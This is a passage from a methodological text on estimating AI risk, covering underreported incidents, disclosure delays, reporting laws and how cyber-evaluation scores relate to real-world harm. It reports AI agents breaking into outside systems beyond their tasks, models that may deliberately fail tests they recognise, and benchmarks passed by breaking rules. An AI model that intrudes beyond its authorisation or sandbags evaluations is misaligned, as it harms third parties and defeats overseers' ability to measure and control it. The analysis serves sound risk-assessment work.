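Every update so far has assumed that the data include every event that occurred during the exposure. This is nearly true for losses of grid power at reactors, because operators notice them and have to report them. An AI incident reaches a public list only if someone notices it, recognises the AI system's part in it and decides to tell others. An analyst who updates on the uncorrected count therefore estimates the rate of reported incidents, which can be far below the rate of all incidents.

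### Where incidents drop out

The *reporting probability*, r, is the chance that an incident enters the count. It is easier to think about as the product of four probabilities: that someone detects the incident, attributes it to an AI system, discloses it, and does so before the analyst counts. Each is conditional on the ones before it. If they are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, then r is 0.096, so the count misses about nine incidents in ten even though no step loses more than 60% of the incidents that reach it.

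One incident from 2026 was nearly lost at several of these steps. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Government systems did not detect the intrusion. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found it in a review of its models' past activity that it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline, with most of the dates coming from emails and text messages later tabled in the Australian parliament.

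| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency's public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the intrusion | 97 |

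Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* has the extra day because it counts from 18 June, the date in the United States. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach.

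Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during a hacking exercise run by the outside evaluator Irregular. Irregular said it told the relevant AI companies in late July, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, 110 to 140 days after they happened, when the Wall Street Journal had already reported them. Google had made sure that the three companies knew, but it saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Although the intrusions had been detected and attributed by the end of July, a public incident count might still omit all three if the newspaper had not reported them.

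### Updating a rate from incomplete reports

Suppose incidents follow a Poisson distribution with rate λ, and each one has the same probability r of entering the count, independently of the others. The number of reports in exposure t then also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean

λ × r × t

If r is known, the gamma update from the first section still works, with rt in place of t. A gamma(a, b) prior becomes

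gamma(a + x, b + rt)

Each report still counts as one whole event, but the exposure time is multiplied by r. If one incident in ten is reported (r = 0.1), ten years without a report provide as much evidence as one year known to have had no incidents.

The next table shows how much this can matter, using the gamma(1.53, 10.63) prior from the first worked example, which has a mean of 0.144 a year. It gives the posterior mean after ten years of observation.

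| Reports in ten years | All events reported (r = 1) | One in ten reported (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.074 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.123 | 0.218 |

If every incident is reported, ten years without a report halve the estimate. If only one incident in ten is reported (r = 0.1), they lower it by less than 10%. A single report in ten years moves the estimate below the prior mean when reporting is complete, but well above it when r = 0.1.

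Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful for AI. Incidents do not come to light independently. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI searched its old logs, and Irregular contacted Google when it learned of the attack. One discovery can therefore lead to a cluster of reports about events from earlier months, so the reports will be more bunched than a Poisson distribution allows. The reporting probability, r, is not constant either. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), which analysed 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, mentions several statistical models for underreporting and notes that all assume a constant reporting probability. For AI incidents in 2026, an analyst would need at least one value of r for the months before July and a higher one for the months after.

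### Why more reports can mean fewer incidents

Suppose a database lists 4 incidents of some kind in one year and 8 in the next. If r, the fraction of incidents that are reported, was 0.2 in the first year, the estimated number of incidents is 4/0.2 = 20. If better monitoring then raised r to 0.5, the estimate for the second year is 8/0.5 = 16, which is a fifth lower even though reports doubled.

Even if both values of r were known exactly, the probability that the true rate fell would be only about two in three, using a Jeffreys prior for each year's rate. With counts as small as 4 and 8, chance could easily have produced the difference between 20 and 16.

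Without outside knowledge of r, the fraction of incidents reported, the analyst can't estimate the true incident rate λ, because the likelihood depends only on the product of λ and r. Eight reports in a year fit equally well with a rate of 8 and perfect reporting, a rate of 16 and r = 0.5, or a rate of 80 and r = 0.1. More years of data do not separate λ from r. Eighty reports in ten years would fix the product at 8 a year to within about 20%, but the true rate could still be 16 or 80.

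When r is uncertain, dividing the number of reports by its average can underestimate the number of incidents. Suppose the analyst thinks r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and has no other information about the incident rate λ (formally, a prior that is flat in log λ). The eight reports then imply 80 incidents if r is 0.1 and 16 if it is 0.5, for a posterior mean of 48. Dividing eight by the average r of 0.3 gives only 27. The proper calculation multiplies both priors by the likelihood in every cell of a two-dimensional grid of λ and r, then sums the results over r.

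### How the public databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from the public, which editors review. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), it accepts allegations as well as proven cases, and near misses as well as actual damage, if an AI system seems to have played a part. AIID sometimes groups related events under one title. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. Its filters also let through stories about general patterns and possible vulnerabilities.

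The databases include some entries that are not incidents and miss many real incidents. According to the framework, underreporting is the bigger problem, and even a database that overcounts probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That assumption is plausible for a broad category with hundreds of entries. It is much less safe for a node where the expected count is zero or one, because a single wrong entry would be the only data. At r = 0.1 in the table above, that entry would raise the estimate from 0.132 to 0.218.

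*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 entries and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable. People also classify incidents differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that submitters and reviewers are likely to be biased, and recommends regular audits of the databases for misreporting and misclassification.

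*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to US investors, warns that incident databases miss whatever the press misses and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In that data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's models may well cause more incidents than most, but the company also has many users and receives unusually heavy press attention, and the incident count can't separate these explanations.

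*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, is the most explicit about this problem. Its counts "track who publishes", so companies with mature disclosure programmes look worse than companies without them. One independent research site supplies the largest block of its sources. The registry also gives a coordinated campaign one record, regardless of how many victims it had. For these reasons, the paper does not treat any of its counts as an estimate of how often agents fail. An analyst who wants to use them that way has to get both r and the exposure from elsewhere, and decide whether to count the three Gemini intrusions as three events or one.

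### Estimating the reporting probability

#### Audits

An auditor can search a sample of logs for incidents and check how many were already on the public list. Suppose the search finds 12 incidents, 3 of which were on the list. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, the distribution for r is beta(3.5, 9.5), with a mean of 0.27 and a 90% interval from 0.10 to 0.48. Eight reports a year would then imply between 17 and 80 incidents a year, before allowing for random variation in the number of reports. Without the audit, the reports would set no upper limit on the number of incidents.

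OpenAI's search of its old logs, which covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", was the closest thing to an audit in 2026. We could estimate r from it if OpenAI published how many qualifying incidents it found and how many of those outsiders already knew about. An outside auditor would have to confirm the classification, since OpenAI has an interest in the answer. Even then the estimate would be somewhat too high, because the auditor would miss some incidents too.

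#### Overlapping databases

*Capture-recapture* comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for two lists of incidents. Suppose list A has 40 incidents, list B has 30, and 12 are on both. List B caught 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all incidents, there must be 100. In general,

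estimated total = (number on A × number on B) / number on both

The two lists have 58 different incidents between them, so 42 are missing from both, and r for the combined list is 0.58.

This assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Databases that copy from each other violate the assumption badly. If the editors of list B copy 14 of the 28 incidents that only A had, B grows to 44 and the overlap to 26. The estimated total falls to 68, even though the copying adds no information about how many incidents occurred. If they copy all 28, the estimate falls to 58, which is the number of incidents already listed, so the lists appear to be complete.

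Sources can also be dependent without any copying. Suppose 50 of the 100 incidents are newsworthy, and each list independently includes 80% of those but only 10% of the rest. Each list then has 45 incidents, the two share about 32, and the estimated total is 62. AIID and AIM both rely largely on the press, so comparing them would mostly measure how thoroughly each covers the incidents that journalists write about. The estimated total is best read as a minimum. A third list helps a little, because the analyst can then model dependence between pairs of lists, but an incident that no journalist hears about is still likely to be missing from all three.

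The method needs sources that detect incidents in different ways, such as developers' logs and victims' security monitoring. The Medicare intrusion was in OpenAI's logs, but the agency had missed it. Two news-based databases can't provide this kind of information.

The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. With four incidents on one list and three on the other, an overlap of two gives an estimated total of 6, and an overlap of one gives 12. With no overlap, the formula gives no finite answer. The analyst then needs a prior for the total, and the estimate will depend mostly on that prior.

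#### Seeded test cases

A company can plant known cases and see how many its monitoring catches. If staff stage 20 harmless break-ins inside a test environment and the monitors flag 7, the Jeffreys prior gives a detection probability of 7.5/21, or 0.36. Planted cases need to be as hard to spot as real ones, but staff who know what triggers their monitors will find it hard to design them that way.

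This tests only the steps that someone inside can observe, and no test of this kind can measure whether a company's executives will choose to publish. It would also work for the receiving end. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day and that also attracted hoaxes. A few authenticated test messages would have shown the agency how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it.

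#### Elicitation

That leaves expert judgment, at least for disclosure. It is better to ask experts about the four steps separately than about r as a whole, because different people know about each step and audits or planted cases can later replace some of the answers. It would be useful to ask people inside AI companies how many of the last ten incidents they knew of had become public. Their answers would cover only incidents the companies detected, so they can't be used to estimate the detection step.

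Errors in the steps multiply. If the panel's estimate for each of the four steps has an error factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the error factor of r is about 2.3. If the same mistaken view of the industry causes all four errors, it is about 5. For a zero count, the error in r hardly matters when r is small, because event-free time then provides little evidence whatever the exact value of r. For a positive count, the error changes the estimated rate by almost the same factor.

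### When disclosure depends on the incident

Google kept quiet because its model had done no damage. If other companies use the same rule, r is higher for damaging incidents than for harmless ones, and using a single value for both gives the wrong answer. In this invented example, 17 of 100 incidents become public, so r is 0.17 overall.

| | True number | Probability of a report | Reports | Estimate using r = 0.17 |
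|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90 | 0.1 | 9 | 53 |
| Damaging | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 47 |

The total is correct, but the estimate for damaging incidents is nearly five times too high, and so is any calculation of expected harm that uses it. Unreported harmless intrusions also matter to a risk model because they provide evidence about the earlier steps in a harmful sequence. A later section covers this use of partly completed harms.

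Concern for reputation has the opposite effect. If companies most want to hide damaging incidents, r for those incidents could be 0.05, and the same overall correction would give about half their true number. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger among AI developers, so the analyst should use a separate r for each level of severity and, where the counts are large enough, for each company.

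OpenAI's record in 2026 suggests that disclosure also depends on who else knows. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that company officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them. For incidents like these, r depends on whether outsiders can see the traces. Misbehaviour inside a company's own network usually leaves no such traces, unlike break-ins at other organisations' websites, so a count built from public reports will understate how common it is.

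### Late reports

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy for disclosing further cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates that include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so OpenAI knew of these three cases for 114, 69 and 38 days before they became public. CNA says the earliest of the six dated from October 2025.

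Delays of this length distort recent counts. Suppose the delay between an incident and its disclosure is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months. An analyst who counts at the end of December will have every disclosure about incidents from January to June, but on average only half of those about incidents from July to December. The year therefore counts as nine months of exposure. If 40% of incidents eventually become public, the term rt in the formula is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 years. Three reports would then give an estimated rate of 10 a year, compared with 7.5 if the analyst ignored the delay.

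The error is worst for the latest months. Under the same assumption, only a quarter of the eventual disclosures about October to December have appeared by the end of the year. If a developer introduced a new safeguard in October, incidents would seem to have fallen by three quarters even if it did nothing. Counting incidents by the date of disclosure avoids this false decline but creates a false surge when older incidents are disclosed together. The Gemini and Medicare intrusions became public within a week of each other in September, yet they happened in May and June, under different safeguards and probably with different models. The analyst should record both dates and assign each incident to the month when it occurred.

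Analysts can use past cases to estimate how long incidents take to become public, but those cases are a biased sample because incidents with very long delays are not public yet. The delays of 97 days for the Medicare portal and 110 to 140 days for Gemini can be measured only because both cases became public. A curve fitted to such delays will underestimate the typical delay unless it allows for incidents that are still not public.

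OpenAI's new policy should shorten some of these delays. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets as six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex investigations have no fixed timetable. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect a third party go on this slower track, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". The targets therefore don't cover intrusions like the one in Australia, which a model of cyber risk most needs. OpenAI also cautions that the six reports are neither a complete account nor evidence of how often such behaviour happens, and an analyst should not treat them as either.

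### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws could raise r and make it easier to estimate. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that the office will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries each year from 2027, so there are no figures to use yet.

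California's law defines incidents narrowly. Stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but Jackson and colleagues give the law's threshold for such a risk as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack fell outside the law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). If California's first summary reports zero incidents, that will be good evidence that no one died in such an incident, but almost no evidence about whether break-ins occurred.

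OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would require developers to look for incidents, which deadlines alone do not do.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Illinois has also passed a law with reporting duties, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines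 for a first report, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harms such as serious damage to health or property.

These time limits start when the developer learns of the incident, or later. Of the 83 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, up to 54 had passed by the time OpenAI's security team recorded the intrusion. A 15-day limit running from 12 August would have brought the email forward by two weeks.

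The laws are also likely to change the counts for reasons unrelated to risk. If reported incidents double in 2027, the cause may be better reporting, as in the example of 4 and 8 reports, and an analyst who keeps the old r would then mistake it for greater danger. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing incidents by month of occurrence and level of severity. Anonymised totals also can't be used for capture-recapture, because outsiders can't match them with the cases in a public database. A regulator that holds the names could do the matching itself and publish only the size of the overlap.

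## Linking evaluation scores to real-world harm

Evaluations mostly avoid the reporting problem because the tester runs every attempt and sees every result. If an AI model takes over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the tester knows both how many attempts succeeded and how many were made. But the corresponding node in a risk model is the probability that criminals using the AI model would take over a real company's network, and the test involves neither criminals nor a real network.

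The earlier phishing example ignored this difference and counted simulated attempts as real ones. Without that assumption, the analyst has to build the likelihood from two relationships: how probable each test score is for a model of a given capability, and how often an attacker using such a model would succeed in the real world. The analyst can learn more about the first relationship by repeating the test, but not about the second.

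### Asking experts to map scores to nodes

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) relied on expert judgment for the second relationship in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and linked the models' nodes to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them.

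For each node, the experts saw about five tasks of increasing difficulty from one benchmark. In the companion methodology by Murray and colleagues, the question is how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to succeed at this step if a given task is the hardest the model can solve. "Hardest" means that the model solves this task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time. Interpolating between the answers gives a curve that maps benchmark performance to the node's value.

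Nine of the 43 experts approached gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds, one for each of ten nodes at each of five levels. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the panel by simulating five different experts.

With the best AI systems of late 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was below the baseline in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. In the scenario that both groups estimated, human and simulated experts differed by 6% on average for probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the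 increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Each point on such a curve is the distribution that experts stated for the node given a benchmark score. A likelihood would instead give the probability of a score given the node's value. Entering a benchmark result into the model selects the experts' distribution for that score level without using Bayes' theorem. The number of test runs doesn't directly affect the selection, so 3 successes in 10 runs and 300 in 1,000 would select the same distribution. The paper acknowledges that "no objectively verifiable data" link benchmark scores to changes in a node.

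An analyst can still use the selected distribution as a prior for later field data, as long as they don't count the same score again in the likelihood. The answers also show how far experts think test results overstate real success. If a model succeeds in 30% of tests of a step and experts expect it to succeed at that step 5% of the time in the field, they are dividing the odds of success by about eight.

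A Bayesian network could instead treat capability as a separate quantity that affects both the score and the node. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes networks of this general kind, with node probabilities based on evaluations.

### A model of the transfer gap

The simplest way to connect a test to a node is to subtract an uncertain quantity, the *transfer gap*, on the log-odds scale:

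log-odds of field success = log-odds of test success − transfer gap

A gap of 2 in log-odds between the test and the field divides the odds of success by e², or about 7.4, so a 30% success rate in the test becomes about 5.5% in the field. The gap has a probability distribution because nobody knows its exact size.

One worked case is The Last Ones, a corporate network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute. An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and was the first model to do so.

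In this example, the node is the probability that an attacker who has such a model and is already inside a company's network takes over that network. The other inputs are invented. A panel gives a median of 1.8% and a 90% interval from 0.16% to 18%, which corresponds to a normal distribution on the log-odds scale with mean −4 and standard deviation 1.5. The gap, on the same scale, has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so its 90% interval corresponds to dividing the odds by between 1.4 and 38.

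The observed rate of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85, with a sampling variance of about 1/(10 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.48. Subtracting the mean gap gives −2.85 as the test's estimate of the node, and adding the gap's variance of 1 gives a total variance of 1.48. The prior's variance is 2.25. Weighting the prior and the test's estimate by the inverse of their variances gives a posterior mean of −3.30 in log-odds. As a probability, the posterior median is about 3.5%, with a 90% interval from 0.8% to 15%.

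This shortcut is slightly inaccurate for ten runs. The next table uses the binomial likelihood, averaged numerically over the possible gaps.

| Evidence | Median | 90% credible interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 1.8% | 0.16 to 18% | 4.4% |
| 3 of 10, treated as real attacks | 18% | 5 to 40% | 19% |
| 3 of 10, with the gap | 3.3% | 0.7 to 14% | 4.9% |
| 300 of 1,000, with the gap | 3.9% | 1.0 to 14% | 5.2% |
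| 6 of 10, with the gap | 7.5% | 1.7 to 27% | 10% |

Treating the test runs as real attacks multiplies the median by ten. When the model includes the gap between test runs and real attacks, the median nearly doubles, but the mean rises only from 4.4% to 4.9%. The test results make the lowest values much less plausible and the highest values slightly less plausible.

Another 990 test runs would change the estimate little, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the gap between test and real-world success rates. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1, no amount of testing can provide more information than directly observing about 25 real attacks, assuming around 4% of them succeed. If the standard deviation is 2, even unlimited runs with a 30% success rate would leave an interval from 0.4% to 17%, almost as wide as the prior's.

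A new version of the model matters more than extra runs of the old one. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts (last row of the table). If the gap is the same for both versions, it cancels when the analyst compares them, so the analyst can be more confident about the relative change than about either estimate, although a harm calculation needs the absolute value. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) similarly finds that rankings hold up better than absolute scores across eight benchmarks.

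### Missing defenders and switched-off safeguards

The gap in the worked case is positive mainly because the simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts, so the AI Security Institute says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A later account from the institute lists the same missing features.

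A small firm with old software and nobody watching its network may closely resemble the test conditions, while a bank may be very different from them. Splitting the node by type of target, with a smaller gap for the small firm, is better than using one very wide gap for both.

The test also starts the AI model with access to the network. In the invented ransomware risk model, getting in was a separate node with a probability of 0.44. If the analyst also increased the gap to allow for the difficulty of getting in, they would count that difficulty twice.

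Safeguards also need separate treatment. The AI Security Institute can test models with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off, but the public gets the models with them on. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access, although they left this factor out because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of the time. If that probability were 40% and the blocked model gave no help, the 4.9% in the table would fall to about 2%. If access is a separate node, modellers can update it when a developer improves its filters without re-estimating the gap.

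### Scores that misstate capability

Some tests give a model too little time or poor tools. Effort is usually measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on its two simulated networks when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no extra skill from the operator. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps at the lower budget, and about 16 in the institute's later runs of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

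A criminal group might spend more on elicitation than the tester did, which can make the gap smaller than it would be from the missing defenders alone, or even negative. The analyst should define the node for an attacker with a stated budget and use results from tests run with a similar budget. If testers have measured success at several budgets, the analyst can use the trend to help estimate the mean of the gap, but extending it far beyond the largest tested budget adds uncertainty.

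A model may also fail a test because it lacks a skill other than the one the test is meant to measure. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office-network part, so its failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment. The later version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

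Successes can also mislead. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cites an audit that found that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let a trivial agent pass or gave credit for wrong answers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends reading the records of what agents did, because a final score doesn't show how an agent reached it. For instance, an agent may have passed by breaking a rule that a real system would enforce. The analyst should correct such cases before counting successes, just as nuclear analysts review failure reports before counting failures.

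A model might also recognise that it is in a test and deliberately fail. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised this concern. Suppose the analyst gives a 10% probability to the model holding back in every run. Write p for its success rate when it tries. The probability of ten failures in ten runs is then

0.9 × (1 − p)^10 + 0.1

The probability of seeing only failures never falls below 0.1, even for a model that would always succeed if it tried. However many failures testers see, high capability therefore becomes at most ten times less plausible relative to very low capability. To learn more, testers need a different kind of evidence, such as tests that are harder to tell apart from real use.

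### Tests that have become too easy

A test is *saturated* when the best models pass nearly everything, so it no longer measures differences between them. The AI Security Institute had this problem in May 2026 with its set of shorter hacking tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

In the worked case, ten successes in ten attempts would give a median of about 25% and a 90% interval from 6% to 65%. The result shows that the model's capability is above some level, but not how far above. The mapping from Cybench or BountyBench has a similar limit, because it has no higher level for a model that solves the hardest task.

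More runs could mislead when scores are near 100%, because the assumption of a constant gap between test and field performance is poor there. If a model's test success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, its odds of success increase tenfold, and the formula also multiplies the field odds by ten. But the improvement may come from fewer careless errors on easy tasks, which would hardly help against a defended network. The analyst should treat a near-perfect score as a lower bound on capability and look for a harder test. The institute plans to use simulated networks with monitoring and real-time incident response.

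### Correlated results and discounted likelihoods

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, so its ten attempts contained about 220 completed steps out of 320. Many steps depend on earlier ones; for example, a model can't use a password it failed to steal. Treating the steps as 320 independent trials with a 69% success rate would therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

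If the model had to complete all 32 steps in order, each of the seven unfinished attempts would contain one failure, and the steps after it would never have been tried. That makes 220 successes and 7 failures, or a success rate of about 97% per step. At that rate, the model would complete all 32 steps 37% of the time, reasonably close to the observed 30%. The 69% is the average share of the attack completed, not an estimate of the success rate for a step or for the whole attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses nine larger milestones, but these also belong to one attack on one network. The safest count for the worked node is the number of complete attempts.

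Other tests have many separate tasks that resemble each other. The analyst can then *discount* the likelihood by raising it to a power w between 0 and 1. For successes and failures, this is the same as multiplying both counts by w, as in the down-weighting of older models. If tasks come in groups of m, and any two results in a group have correlation ρ, a common choice is

w = 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, 200 tasks in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, have w = 0.15, so they count as about 30 independent tasks, and 60 successes count as about nine. If the analyst has no estimate of the correlation, repeating the update with several powers, such as 1, 0.5 and 0.1, helps show whether the choice matters.

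A discount can't replace the transfer gap. Suppose the analyst treats the simulated network as a real one but raises the likelihood to the power 0.1 to be cautious. The 3 successes in 10 then count as 0.3 in 1, and the posterior median is 3.1%, close to the gap model's 3.3%. But with 300 successes in 1,000, the same power leaves 30 in 100, and the median rises to about 29%, because the discounted likelihood is wider but still peaks at the test's success rate. Many evaluations need both the discount, because they have fewer independent results than the count suggests, and the gap, because the test is easier or harder than the real task.

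### What data could estimate the gap

Measuring the gap between test and field performance requires the success rate of the same AI system at the same step in both settings. Very little published work reports both rates.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge tests of AI agents by how well rankings in the test predict rankings outside it. This would help evaluators choose a test, but it wouldn't measure how much performance differs between the test and the field. The two rankings would agree perfectly even if every model's odds of success were seven times lower in the field.

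*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the nearest comparison, a customer service experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. A phishing test that uses simulated employees could have the same problem, in which case a single estimate of the gap between simulated and real results would be wrong for both easy and hard targets.

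Field results without a matching test are easier to find. In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK case study from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, teams used AI models to look for weaknesses in public government code. In a month, they identified 407 across nine organisations, including some critical ones, for £13,000 in token costs. This is good evidence that the models can find flaws in real software, but it doesn't give a success rate, because the study doesn't report how many weaknesses the models missed. The teams also had expert help, and other controls already protected against some of the weaknesses.

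An organisation could plant known flaws in a copy of its real code, then compare an AI system's success rate on that code with its rate on a benchmark. Authorised attacks on real networks would come closer to the node in the worked example. The AI Security Institute has done something in between. It used frontier models for two weeks to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own platform, and they found several real problems. Trials with human participants could measure another part of the gap between scores and harm, which is the difference between what a model can do and what a person achieves with it.

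Testers can also measure parts of the gap between evaluation scores and real-world harm in the laboratory. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts on an undefended network and in 1 of 10 when defenders are added. The difference in log-odds is 1.35, but its standard error is about 1.3, so the defenders' effect is very uncertain. With 100 attempts on each network and the same success rates, the standard error falls to 0.4. Extra runs are therefore much more useful for comparing two conditions than for measuring one more precisely.

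Even good paired data would leave the gap for a new step uncertain. Suppose researchers measured the gap precisely for five steps and found 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3 and 3.0. The average is 2, but the 90% range for the next step's gap would still be about 0.3 to 3.7, because five values give only a rough estimate of how much gaps vary. This is almost exactly the range assumed in the worked case. An analyst who wants a narrower range for one important step would do better to measure its gap directly, in conditions as close to the field as possible.

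## Using small or inconclusive uplift studies

Uplift studies measure how much people can achieve with an AI model's help, which the model's own test scores don't show. Researchers give one group an AI system and a control group only the tools they would otherwise use, usually the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a task. The best studies assign people to groups at random, so other differences between them tend to even out. If 10% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeed, the uplift ratio is 2, and a risk model can multiply its baseline probability for the corresponding step by 2.

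Uplift studies are expensive, so most are small, and many end with "no statistically significant difference". A small study can easily miss a real effect, so such a result does not justify setting the ratio to 1. The result should still inform the estimate, because even a small study can make very large effects implausible.

### Nine completions among 153 people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest laboratory trial published by February 2026. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using safer materials. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet.

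The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The one-sided P-value is 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The result is therefore compatible with both no uplift and a doubling of the completion rate. The observed counts are only about 2.5 times as probable under no uplift as under a doubling, but more than 30 times as probable under no uplift as under a fivefold increase. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is fair if "large" means a fivefold increase, but not if it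 means a doubling.

The trial is more informative about the change in percentage points. The completion rate was 1.4 points lower with AI, and the interval runs from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. Murray and colleagues describe earlier work by Righetti and by Halstead on hypothetical results of this kind. One question was how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The trial's tasks were simpler, so its interval doesn't answer that question. On the trial's own tasks, a ten-point increase looks unlikely, although a doubling of the completion rate is still plausible.

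### How many completions to expect

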